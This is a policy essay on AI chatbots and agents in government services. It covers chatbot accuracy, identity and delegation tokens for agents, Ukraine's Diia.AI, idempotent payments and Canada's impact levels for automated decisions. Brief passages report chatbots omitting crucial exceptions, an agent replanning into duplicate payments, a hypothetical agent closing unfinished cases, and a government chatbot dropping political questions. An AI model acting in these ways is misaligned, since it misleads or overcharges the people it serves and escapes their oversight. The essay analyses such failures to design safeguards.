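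Some omissions, such as a missing link, may do no harm, but leaving out an exception can reverse the answer. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that Dan Neidle, a tax expert, asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, when the limit is £100,000. A parent who believed this might accept a larger pay rise and lose the support. LITRG also found lower accuracy on tax questions than the government's figure of 90%, though it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller.

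Ian Murray, the minister responsible, defended the chatbot as "much more accurate than the human context". The published pilot results include no score for staff answering the same questions, so readers can't use them to check his claim. He may still be right, especially if British call centres resemble Canada's.

### Controls for informational services

GovStack's controls for this tier do not address accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes some that do. When a user asks a question, the software searches GOV.UK for passages close to it in meaning and ranks passages from more authoritative and current documents higher. It then passes the passages to a language model with instructions to answer only from that text and to cite it, so the user can open the source and check the answer.

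Citing official text makes invented rules less likely, but it is much less effective against omissions, since the model can quote a real page and leave out the sentence that matters. MyCity was also supposed to rely on official pages, and it still gave wrong answers. Many users will not open the link. When LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment, the answer opened with a confident "No" and only later suggested checking whether total income was over the threshold. When an answer depends on a fact the user hasn't given, the chatbot should ask for it or state the condition in the first sentence.

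A government chatbot also has to refuse some questions. GOV.UK Chat sorts questions by type, so that a request for personal advice gets a different response from a question about a published rule. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer. The Open Data Institute tested general-purpose chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts and found that they rarely answered that they did not know. However, an agency can use refusals to avoid embarrassment. The US government's America.gov chatbot, launched in September 2026, at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, then stopped addressing certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Agencies should publish a list of the subjects their chatbots refuse to discuss.

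Before release, an agency can test the chatbot on questions whose correct answers experts have agreed on. It should ask each question several times, because one correct response proves little, as the rent question showed, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the source material changes. Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes plans to expand the agency's generative chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, and a good score on the first 6,000 would reveal little about the chatbot's accuracy on the rest.

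Some people need to talk to an official who can see their records. At the time of its pilots, GOV.UK Chat could not transfer them to one, although the government was working on it. In *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, Sundaram (2026) reports that New York City has proposed making businesses that use automated customer service offer customers a person. A government that offers the same needs enough staff who know the answers. In 2024–25, callers to Canada's tax agency waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent, and the agency diverted 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the callers an agent.

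### Sampling answers and correcting mistakes

An official cannot approve each answer before the user sees it. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to respond, and its developers would like it to be faster.

Checking every answer afterwards would take far too many people. Canadians have asked Charlie more than 18 million questions. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 1.5 million hours, or about 1,100 people working six hours a day for a year. The Canada Revenue Agency says that its generative chatbot scored about 90% in tests before release but that it cannot confirm the real-world rate without reviewing every interaction. But a random sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, and one person could review them in 14 working days.

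An overall rate can hide poor answers on a particular subject. If only 30 of those 1,000 answers concerned capital gains tax, the margin of error for that subject would be about 11 points, so the agency should draw separate samples for subjects where mistakes are expensive. It should also check extra answers that tell people they owe nothing or cannot claim, because those people are unlikely to complain. GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring flags possible problems for staff, which helps them find bad answers, but the flagged answers are not a random sample and cannot replace one.

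Reviewers must also be able to recognise mistakes. Canada's tax agency spent over 130,000 hours reviewing more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25. In the sample of those reviews that auditors examined, the agency's evaluators had rated every business-tax call accurate and complete, but the auditors judged only half of those calls complete.

When the agency's evaluators found a mistake, nobody told the caller. The auditors found no action to correct the misinformation, so the caller could act on an answer the agency knew was wrong. A chatbot could make correction easier. GOV.UK Chat saves each user's conversations for 90 days, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, so the government could attach a correction to the original answer and alert the user. For the person who gave her sister a house, an alert within the first 60 days would still leave time to report the gift.

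## Transactional services: authentication, delegation and safe retries

A transactional service can charge a car owner the wrong renewal fee, whereas a chatbot can only misstate it. Suppose his registration expires on 31 March, and he asks an AI agent on his phone to renew it for $120. The agent has to connect to the transport agency's system, show that it is acting for him, send the renewal with the payment and bring back a receipt. A thief could impersonate him, the agent could do something he never asked for, or the connection could fail halfway and leave nobody sure whether he has paid.

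### Logging in and proving an identity

Identity proofing establishes who someone is, usually once, when they open an account. The agency might compare the applicant's face with a passport photo. Authentication establishes, at later visits, that the person logging in controls the secrets or devices attached to the account. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set separate requirements for the two, and either can fail while the other works. If a thief opens an account in someone else's name and links it to her own phone, she will pass every later login, so only proofing could have stopped her. A login may not reveal a name either, since NIST allows the identifier it produces to be pseudonymous.

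NIST grades the strength of a login on three authenticator assurance levels:

| Level | What the user must prove | Resistance to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | Control of one factor, such as a password | Not required |
| AAL2 | Control of two different factors | The service must offer a resistant option |
| AAL3 | Control of two different factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device | Compulsory |

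GovStack asks for AAL2. The car owner could meet it with a single device that needs a second factor to unlock, such as a security key with a fingerprint reader. He could also combine a physical device, such as a phone that generates codes, with a password or a biometric match. A password and a face scan alone would not be enough, because NIST does not accept a biometric as an authenticator by itself.

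AAL2 stops a thief who has only the owner's stolen password, but it does not always stop phishing. If the owner follows a link to a fake renewal site and types in his password and the six-digit code from his phone, the thief can enter both on the real site within seconds. A passkey would prevent this because it is tied to the real site's address and will not work on the fake one. But AAL2 only requires the agency to offer such an option, and the owner may prefer the codes.

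Stronger logins also turn away genuine users, because people change their phone numbers, share a handset with a relative or have no mobile phone. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a million owners renew online each year and 2% of them cannot produce a second factor when they need it. Requiring AAL2 would turn away those 20,000 people. If impostors made one in every 10,000 renewal attempts and AAL2 stopped 90% of those, it would prevent 90 impersonations, or one for about every 222 genuine owners turned away.

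That burden might be justified for an address change, which could let a thief redirect someone's new driving licence. It looks much too high for a vehicle renewal, where an impostor would mostly be paying a stranger's bill. GovStack puts both in the same tier with the same login. An agency could reasonably let anybody pay for a renewal with the number plate and a code from the reminder letter, as long as the page showed nothing private. Where a service does show personal information, NIST requires US federal agencies to use at least AAL2. People without phones can still use such a service, because NIST's permitted methods include a list of one-time codes, which an agency could print and post. The service also needs a counter or telephone line for people who lose the list.

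The agency can't tell from any of this whether the owner's agent will do what he wants. Even if he logs in properly and the authentication works as designed, his agent could submit the renewal for the wrong car.

### A limited permission for the agent

The owner could give the agent his password and read out the code when it arrives. The agency could not then tell the two apart, and the agent could do anything he can do, including transferring the car to someone else. NIST states that its assurance levels protect against credential theft but not against willing sharing, which few technical controls can detect. A borrowed login would also be impractical for long tasks. NIST recommends ending an AAL2 session after 24 hours at most, or after an hour without activity, so an agent instructed in January could not stay logged in until March.

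Delegation gives the agent a recorded, limited permission of its own. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out what the service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action it is attempting. GovStack would put this information into a token with four parts. For the renewal, they might look like this:

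| Part of the token | Example | What the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The account holder | Is the car registered to this person? |
| Agent | The agent on his phone | Does the sender hold this agent's key? |
| Scope | Renew the registration of one named car | Is this request a renewal of that car? |
| Expiry | Midnight on 31 March | Is the token still valid? |

To create the token, the owner logs in to the agency himself at AAL2, so the agent never learns his password. The agency displays the permission the agent has requested, and the owner approves it. The agency then signs the token cryptographically, so that any later alteration would invalidate the signature, and sends it to the agent. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the agency's gateway runs the four checks before passing the request on.

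The protection this gives depends mostly on the scope. With permission to "manage vehicles", the agent could cancel the registration by mistake and still pass all four checks. Even the narrow scope in the table has no limit on the payment or the number of uses, because GovStack's four constraints include neither. An agency should add both for anything that costs money. A scope such as "Renew this car once, for no more than $120" would stop the agent from also buying a personalised number plate or paying twice.

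Typing the same limit into the agent's instructions is a weaker safeguard. As South and colleagues point out, the service is not informed of restrictions that exist only in a prompt, and the agent might not follow them. They propose translating a person's ordinary-language permissions into formal access rules that others can audit. But the translation can introduce mistakes. For example, if the owner writes "keep my car legal", it is unclear whether he wants the agent to pay a parking fine. The agency's approval page should display the finished rule so that he can correct it before he agrees.

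An agent with a correct authorisation token can still make a mistake. For example, a car owner who plans to sell the car in May may want only six months' registration. If the agent buys twelve months for less than the token's spending limit, it wastes the owner's money while acting within its permission.

### Unsettled standards for agent identity

Much of the technology for delegation already exists. When somebody lets a calendar app read their appointments, the app normally receives a limited token through the OAuth 2.0 protocol. A related standard, OpenID Connect, lets one service confirm to another who has logged in. South and colleagues would extend both with credentials for agents, which would contain the agent's identifier and could list its known limitations. A service could then send a case to a person if, for example, it contained a video the agent could not process.

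The standards bodies have not finished adapting these tools. NIST's guidelines describe their users as employees, contractors and private individuals, and an agent is none of these. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, has one working group on authentication for agents and another on payments, which is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists the problems the groups have to solve: services have no consistent way to verify what a user intended, they cannot reliably confirm which agent they are dealing with, and users may have to expose their credentials to agents.

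It is not obvious what counts as the same agent after an update. The owner might approve an agent in January, and its supplier might replace the underlying language model in February. The agency would still accept the token because the agent's cryptographic key would still work, although the software might now behave quite differently. Cancelling the permission after every update would annoy people, but if the agency ignored updates, it could infer little about the software from the agent's name. An agency could compromise by issuing short-lived permissions for single tasks, which leave less time for the software to change.

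Even before a final standard exists, governments can control the agents they run. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published an addendum on agentic AI to the government's AI technical standard. It requires agencies to give each agent a unique identity with its own access privileges, and to prevent agents from granting themselves more access. If an agency's renewal agent and refund agent shared one account, investigators would struggle to tell which had sent a payment.

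### Diia.AI in Ukraine

Diia.AI, the assistant on the Ukrainian government's digital services platform, completes some services inside a chat. The government introduced it on the Diia website in autumn 2025, with income certificates as the first service. A user types "I need an income certificate", and the document appears in their account. The mobile version arrived in May 2026 and added residence certificates for adults and children, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). It was still in open beta at the time.

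For traffic fines, the agent notifies the user and provides a payment link, although the ministry also advertises payment itself. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ в "Дії" зможе сам платити штрафи*, which relays an interview with Roman Kyslyi, the country's chief AI officer, reports that the agent checks for a fine and the user then pays it. Kyslyi's team plans to let people authorise the agent to pay small fines automatically, for example those up to 200 hryvnias.

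At present, the agent mostly fetches documents. Issuing the same certificate twice does almost no harm, so certificates are a sensible place to start. Automatic payments, unlike certificates, would need protection against duplicates.

Users have to log in to the Diia website before they type a request, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. Neither the ministry's announcement of the mobile version nor *Diia.AI*, the launch article by then minister Fedorov, specifies the login method. People can use Diia's electronic signature to log in to other organisations' services. Diia's *Integration scenarios* describes the signature as a photo check followed by a five-digit code. It would meet AAL2 only if it also depended on something physical, such as a key stored on the user's phone. Because Diia.AI belongs to the same platform as the services it calls, it avoids the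 hardest part of delegation, which is persuading an agency to trust an outside company's agent.

The published results mostly count users:

| Period | Reported use |
|---|---|
| First two weeks on the website | 20,000 users and 64,000 messages |
| By March 2026 | More than 200,000 users and more than 6,000 certificates |
| By June 2026, website | More than 350,000 users and 2 million messages |
| First month in the mobile app | 3 million users |

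The early figures come from *A global case study from Google* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine), which adds that a quarter of all income certificates on the release day came through the chat. The March figures are in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). They work out at about one certificate for every 33 users, so most people were probably asking questions or trying it out. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports the ministry's later counts. These numbers show that people want the service, but they don't include how many requests failed or how many users received the wrong document. The government should publish both figures before it lets the agent spend anyone's money.

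### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

In the transport agency example, the owner's agent sends the renewal request with the $120 payment and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the agency may have taken the money and renewed the registration, but its reply was lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If it gives up, the owner may end up driving an unregistered car. If it sends the request twice more and the agency processes all three copies, the owner pays $360.

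An idempotency key solves this by letting the agency recognise a repeated request:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent's software generates a long random key and saves it with the request.
2. The agency looks for the key in its records. It finds nothing, so it saves the key, marks it "in progress" and adds a fingerprint of the request (a short code calculated from the content).
3. The agency takes the payment, renews the registration and saves the result beside the key, including the receipt number.
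4. The reply gets lost, and the agent resends the same request with the same key.
5. The agency finds the key, skips the payment and returns the saved result.

The owner pays only once, no matter how many times the agent repeats the last two steps. The third request returns a replay of the response to the first, with the same receipt number.

If a request arrives with a known key but different content, the agency should reject it. Suppose the first request was for a twelve-month renewal and the second is for six months. Replaying the first result would lead the agent to wrongly report a six-month renewal, and processing the second request would charge the owner again. The agency can detect the difference by comparing fingerprints, and the agent then has to find out what happened before continuing.

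Two copies of the request may also arrive at nearly the same moment. If the agency's software checks for the key and saves it in separate steps, it can find no saved key for either copy and send both on to payment. The database therefore has to check for the key and save it in one indivisible step, so that only one copy proceeds. The other gets a reply that the renewal is in progress.

A crash is harder to handle because the payment usually takes place in another company's system. The agency's server may fail after the card payment has gone through but before the agency has saved the result. When the server restarts, the key is still marked "in progress", and the agency can't tell whether the owner has paid. The agency needs to attach its own key to the request it sends to the payment company, so that it can safely resend the request.

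Agencies also can't keep keys forever. If the agency deletes them after 24 hours and the owner's phone loses its connection on Friday evening, the agency will treat the copy that the agent sends on Monday as a new request. A rule against selling the same car a second registration for the same year would give better protection here, and the agency could return the existing receipt instead. Diia.AI has a comparable check for credit reports, which Ukrainians can get free once a year. If a user has already had this year's report, the agent gives the date when the next one becomes available, according to Channel 24's *Від цифрової до агентивної держави*. But such a rule works only where a second request is never legitimate. Somebody may want to make two equal payments towards the same tax bill, and in that case the agency has to rely on keys.

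### Retry storms

Keys prevent duplicate charges but not duplicate requests. Suppose the payment system has failed, and three layers of software each make up to three attempts. The agent's software sends its request to the agency's gateway three times, the gateway calls the renewal service three times for each of those requests, and the renewal service calls the payment system three times for each call it receives. The payment system then receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for a single renewal. If 10,000 owners are renewing on the last day of the month, it could receive 270,000 requests instead of 10,000, and the extra traffic, which engineers call a retry storm, could keep it from recovering.

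Backoff makes each layer wait longer after every failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This gives the payment system time to recover, and once an attempt succeeds, no more are made. The waits should also be partly random. If requests from 10,000 agents fail at the same moment and all the agents wait exactly two seconds, they will all retry at once. If the retries are spread randomly over a minute, about 167 arrive each second.

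If the outage outlasts the waits, though, backoff alone still leads to 27 requests. It is better to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the failure back up, which cuts the maximum to three. The organisations involved must then agree on which layer retries, but the owner's agent may come from a company that the transport agency has never heard of. The agency can at least refuse excess requests at its gateway and tell the agent the earliest time it should try again.

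### A new plan with a new key

AI agents can bypass idempotency keys in a way ordinary programs usually don't. After a timeout, an ordinary program resends its saved request with the same key. An agent's language model may instead respond to the timeout message by making a new plan. It might restart the renewal, fill in the details again and send what is technically a new request, for which the software creates a new key. The agency finds no matching key and charges the owner a second time, since both requests are valid and he did ask for a renewal.

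The new request may also differ in its details. Like the MyCity chatbot, Diia.AI can answer identical questions differently, as Fedorov explains. The same variation might change twelve months to six in a second payment attempt. Having the model plan again also adds another layer of retries. If it makes three plans and each sets off the 27 requests described above, the payment system could receive 81 requests under three different keys, and the owner could pay three times once the system recovers.

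Telling the model to reuse its key would help, but this relies on the model following the instruction just after its plan has failed. It is safer for the software around the model to create one key for the owner's task and attach it to every attempt, even if the plan changes. The agency can also make the delegation token valid for only one successful renewal, so that a second payment fails even with a new key. The token must remain usable after a genuine failure, or the owner will have to approve the renewal again.

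The agent also needs a safe way to find out what happened. The Digital Transformation Agency advises Australian agencies to provide fallbacks for tools that time out or return unexpected responses. For the renewal, a good fallback would be a request that reads the registration's current expiry date. The agent could repeat this request without changing anything. It would resend the payment only if the registration had not been renewed and no payment was still in progress.

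### Why a label on a tool is not enforcement

To choose between reading a date and making a payment, an agent needs to know what each available tool does. The Model Context Protocol, created by the AI company Anthropic, is a common way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. A server using the protocol can label each tool it offers:

| Tool at the transport agency | Read-only | Idempotent | Destructive |
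|---|---|---|---|
| Look up expiry date | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Renew registration, with a key | No | Yes | No |
| Cancel registration | No | Yes | Yes |

Cancelling is idempotent because a second cancellation has no further effect, but it is destructive because the first one removes something the owner had. Software on the owner's phone could use the labels to run read-only tools freely, retry idempotent ones after a timeout and ask him before using a destructive one. Under the protocol's defaults, the software should treat a tool without labels as able to change things, possibly destructively, and as unsafe to repeat.

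But the protocol treats these labels as hints. The server's developers write them, and the protocol doesn't force the tool to match them. Suppose a programmer correctly labels a tool called "check renewal status" as read-only. A year later, a colleague changes it so that it also settles any outstanding fines, but forgets to update the label. The agent's software would keep running the tool without asking the owner, and a careful agent might run it several times.

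The system behind a tool has to enforce the limits on what the tool can do. If the lookup tool connects to the database through a read-only account, it cannot pay a fine, however it is labelled. The Australian addendum takes this approach, advising agencies to limit each agent to the tools it needs, keep approvals in place for high-impact tools, and build in safeguards that agents cannot bypass.

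Boston is testing an agent interface on data where mistakes do little harm. The city runs a Model Context Protocol server that lets AI systems query its open data, including building permits and snow routes. StateScoop's *Boston’s CIO wants the public … to use his open-source agentic AI tools* reports that Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer, plans to open the server to the public. According to PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data*, he considers open data a practical testing ground because the information is already public. The *Boston Core* listing on MCP Market, a directory of such servers, describes the access as read-only. Because the service only provides information, an agent can repeat a query without charging anyone.

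Garces has mentioned permits and reservations as other systems that such a server could connect to. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, he argues that a server in the middle makes the results more consistent, because AI tools respond differently depending on how people prompt them. That seems right, and it is better than leaving agents to guess how to use web pages. But the Burnes Center for Social Change, at Northeastern University, warns that agents could reserve scarce services, submit fraudulent requests or overwhelm public systems with traffic. An agent that books five tennis courts to keep its owner's options open might have a valid login, a valid token and a different key for each booking. The city would need to limit bookings per person, and that limit has to come from city policy rather than from a protocol.

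### Confirmation, receipts and undo

The owner can catch some mistakes if the agency asks him to confirm the renewal before it takes payment. The confirmation should give the number plate, the period and the price. The agency should generate it from the request it received, because a summary written by the agent might repeat the agent's error. If the owner sees "12 months" when he wanted six, he can stop the payment.

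Users asked to confirm too many actions would soon approve them without reading. Diia.AI's plan to pay small fines automatically is a reasonable response, and the proposed ceiling keeps each loss small. But people also notice that a fine is wrong when they go to pay it. If an assistant has already paid a 150-hryvnia fine for a car its user sold last year, she might never find out about the mistake. A short delay before each automatic payment, with a notice, would let users object and preserve most of the convenience.

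Receipts help owners catch mistakes that the confirmation didn't prevent. The agency should send the receipt directly to the owner as well as to the agent, since an agent that has paid twice may report only one payment. The receipt should identify the car, the amount, the agent and the permission the agent used, and explain how to dispute the transaction.

Some transactions are easy to undo. If the owner has paid twice, the agency can return $120 and leave the registration alone. The refund needs an idempotency key too, or retries after a timeout could refund him three times. Cancelling a renewal is harder, because the owner may already have driven the car, and his insurer may have relied on the new expiry date. The Australian addendum gives automatic rollback as an example of a fail-safe. Rollback suits a transaction that has stopped halfway, but once other people have acted on the result,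 restoring the old record can create a second mistake. An agency should work out in advance which changes it can reverse and for how long, and require confirmation before making the others.

All of these controls can work while the agency charges the wrong fee. Suppose its records list the owner's small petrol car as a diesel van, for which renewal costs $180. He assumes the price has gone up and raises the ceiling in his token. He logs in at AAL2, the agent stays within its permission, the agency charges him exactly once, and the receipt accurately records the $180. The login establishes who he is, the token establishes what he allowed, and the key prevents a second charge, but none of them checks the agency's record against the car. He would need an official who could look at the evidence and change the result.

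## Canada's four impact levels, and how other governments would class the same service

Since April 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess their software with a questionnaire. The total score places each system at one of four impact levels, which determine whether an official must be involved in the decision. Canada scores each system separately, so two systems in the same benefits office can receive different levels, whereas GovStack sorts services into tiers by example.

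The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the directive, amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims of the amendments as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, sets the old and proposed wording side by side. The adopted text numbers some sections differently from the draft, so a department should check its duties against the final version.

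### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers even software that only assists an officer. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's statute exempts it. The agency could therefore use a risk score to choose tax audits without assigning the score an impact level, although GovStack would put it in its top tier.

If a department bought or built a system before April 2020, the directive applies only after a significant modification, such as using the system on a new group of people. A security patch does not count as a significant modification.

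The Government of Canada's rules cover triage tools, which sort cases into queues, only when the tools replace someone's judgement. They cover a program that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has worked out, but not one that sorts them by age or province under a statutory rule, because applying a clear rule replaces no one's judgement. A program that applies a clear rule can still do serious harm if it uses an outdated version of the rule, as in the Australian cancellations of income support. A Canadian department could argue that such a program needed no assessment.

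### What the levels mean

The levels depend on how severe an effect is, how easily it can be reversed and how long it lasts. Relevant effects include those on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and on ecosystems.

| Level | Effect | Reversible? | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Easily | Brief | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | Probably | Short-term | 26–50% |
| III | High | With difficulty | Possibly ongoing | 51–75% |
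| IV | Very high | No | Perpetual | 76–100% |

These three properties can indicate different levels. Suppose the woman who lost her job waits six weeks for income support. The agency can later pay her everything it owes, so the delay looks moderate, reversible and short. But if her landlord evicts her in the fifth week, that payment will not get her flat back. The agency cannot know in advance which claimants will be evicted, so the level it chooses depends on whether it considers the typical claimant or the one who suffers most.

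The 2024 draft expanded the descriptions to cover the sensitivity of the data and the context, including who the clients are and what technology the department uses. This brought the descriptions closer to the questionnaire, which had always measured more than the effect on people.

### Scoring a benefits-triage tool

A hypothetical tool at the agency handling the woman's claim uses a statistical model to predict how hard each claim will be to decide, based on the claim, payslips and tax record. Simple claims go to a fast queue, where an officer decides them within three days. The others go to a slow queue, where people wait about six weeks. Officers make every decision to grant or refuse a claim.

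The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the number of questions and the maximum score in each of six risk areas. The points in the fourth column below are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Triage tool | Main reason for the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 | Claimants are short of money and some are disabled |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 | An outside supplier built and configured it |
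| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 | Staff cannot fully explain its predictions |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 | It supports decisions on benefits |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 | A long wait may cost someone a home |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 | It combines tax records with scanned payslips |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 | |

The raw score is 96 out of 169, or 57%, which is level III.

Another 41 questions measure mitigation and are worth up to 75 points. Ten points are for consultations, and 65 are for measures such as checking the data, keeping an audit trail, letting people contest decisions and protecting privacy. A department deducts 15% from the raw score if it gets at least 60 of the mitigation points (80%), and nothing otherwise.

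Suppose the department gets 50 points for its safeguards but only two for consultation. Its total is 52, so the tool stays at level III. The department then consults widely enough to earn all ten consultation points, which raises its total to 60. The deduction cuts the risk score from 96 to 81.6, which is 48% of the maximum, and the tool drops to level II. The tool sorts claims as it did before, but the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

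The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures a level requires doesn't change the level; only a new assessment can. But every department completes the questionnaire at least twice, at the start of design and again before launch, and can give improved answers the second time. There is a case for rewarding departments that consult, since claimants may point out problems the designers missed. But a lighter peer review or quicker approval would be a safer reward than letting departments remove the officer.

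Missing information can also lower the level, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If the team could not yet answer data questions worth 12 of its 30 points, the raw score would be 84, just under 50%, and the tool would again be at level II. The second assessment should correct this, because by then the team ought to know what data the tool uses. A department that still doesn't know has a riskier system, and giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage it to find out.

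The weights also limit how much harm to people can raise the score. The decision and impact areas are worth 60 points together, and a system that got all 60 and nothing elsewhere would score 36%, which is level II. To reach level III, it would need about 25 more points from areas such as its data, its algorithm or the way the department runs the project. Real systems with grave effects will usually get those points, since they tend to use sensitive personal data. But a simple program with well-organised data could do a lot of damage and still score lower than a complicated one that did less.

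### What each level requires

The requirements in the 2024 draft rise with the level, though several change only once or twice across the four.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice | As level I | Notice also points to the published explanation | As level III |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As level II | As level II |
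| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | Basic training for each role | As level I | Recurring training that covers technical aspects | As level III |
| Human role | System may decide alone | As level I | Person makes the final decision | As level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

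A deputy head is the top official in a department, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below. Under the previous version, neither had to approve systems at the two lower levels. For a level I system, departments had to publish the assessment and a plain-language explanation, but they did not have to post a notice in the channels people used for the service.

Requirements for human review increase most between levels II and III. At the two lower levels, people check the system's quality and can override it, but nobody has to look at a case before the decision takes effect. At level III, the department must define where people take part in the process, and a person must make the final decision. Both requirements were already in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version. The draft added that the reviewer must check the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy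 and appropriateness". This is more than GovStack requires of reviewers, although the draft sets no minimum review time and does not list the evidence an officer must see.

An officer already decides every claim in the triage example, so the department could argue that it complied with level III without changing its process. But the tool can harm claimants before an officer sees their claims. If it wrongly puts the woman's claim in the slow queue, she waits six weeks before an officer opens her file and correctly grants it.

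A fair reading of the draft is that placing a claim in a queue is itself an assessment that someone should review. If the tool sends 3,000 of 10,000 daily claims to the slow queue and each placement takes a minute to check, nine officers could check them all. A minute is too short to decide a claim but may be enough to see that a claimant has one employer, two payslips and nothing that needs investigating.

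The explanation rules also don't cover the woman in the slow queue. When the agency refuses a claim, it must explain to the claimant the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. She has not been refused, so she gets only the general notice and the published explanation, and she may never learn that a prediction caused her wait. The same concern applies beyond benefits, because Canada's immigration department also uses software to triage visa applications.

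The draft also required departments to record complaints and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct problems. For the triage tool, if officers repeatedly moved claims from the slow queue to the fast one, that would show that the model was misjudging some kind of case. The draft reduced what outsiders could see by removing a duty, subject to exceptions, to release custom source code that the government owns. It also removed from the table a requirement for recovery and continuity plans, which matter if officers have to sort claims by hand when the tool fails.

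### Who checks the score

The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire that determines how much outside scrutiny the system gets. A department that wrongly scores its system at level I needs no peer review, so no outside expert sees the mistake. At level II or III, the single reviewer may be a contractor the department pays.

Self-scoring uses the department's knowledge of its own data and procedures, and is much faster than having a central office assess every system. Requiring the answers early also makes a team think about harm while it can still change the design. But self-scoring is weaker in borderline cases. If one official judges that the triage tool's data poses moderate rather than high risk, a human might no longer have to make the final decision, and that official may be under pressure to launch on time.

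The main check is that departments must publish their final results on the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site, where a claimants' group could compare the answers with its members' experience. The 2024 draft had peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. It also required a senior official to approve a summary of how the system's use is fair, effective and transparent, and to send it to the Secretariat before launch. The department writes the summary, so it reflects the department's own view, but a named official has to vouch for the answers and the Secretariat learns that the system exists.

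An outsider also needs to know which assessments are missing. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* points to a public register of AI systems the government uses. Anyone can compare the register with the published assessments, but a missing assessment doesn't prove a breach of the directive, since many AI systems play no part in administrative decisions. The comparison would also miss fixed-rule programs that the directive covers but that are not AI. The government could make the comparison unnecessary by adding each system's impact level to the register, or the reason it has none.

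The consequences for a department that does not comply are less clear. The previous version's section on consequences allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board thought appropriate. The draft deleted that section, perhaps because a separate government framework already deals with compliance. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a firm's guide to the directive, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

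### When the tool becomes an agent

The impact levels are based on a system's effects and don't specify which of an agent's many small actions need a person's approval. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* offers guidance on this problem and tells departments to check separately whether the directive applies.

The guide illustrates four degrees of autonomy using the example of scheduling a meeting. Software may suggest a time, draft an invitation for approval, send the invitation itself, or keep rescheduling as people's calendars change. These degrees are separate from the impact levels. Software that only suggests refusing a benefit may do far more harm than software that reschedules meetings without asking anyone.

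The guide's first principle is bounded autonomy, which means setting narrow limits on the data, tools and permissions an agent has. If the triage tool were an agent, the department might label it "draft only", let it read claims and recommend a queue, and give it no means of moving a claim. The second is recoverability, which means staff should be able to pause or stop the agent and return the system to a safe state, using a log the agent cannot alter. Where an action cannot be fully undone, the guide calls for previews, human approvals and a legal review of whether an agent is suitable.

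A hypothetical case study in the guide shows why an agency needs both principles. An agent drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. During a surge in demand, it starts closing unfinished cases because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. In the well-run version, the team has removed the agent's ability to change a case's status, but the surge still leads it to trigger closures. An alert goes off, and staff reopen the cases. The guide presents this as a success, but a hypothetical example is not evidence that real safeguards would work as well. The example does show how a limit can fail when one permitted action triggers another, and why staff need a way to reverse the result.

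For actions that change a record, make a payment or send a message, the guide recommends a review or confirmation step unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". Correcting a spelling mistake in an internal note would not need this step. Moving the woman's claim to the slow queue would, because an officer could move it back in seconds but that would not undo the weeks of delay.

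This test works for services that fall into more than one of GovStack's tiers, because it depends on the action rather than the service's name. But a department that judged only the first step would let an agent change an address without asking, even if the change would later stop a benefit.

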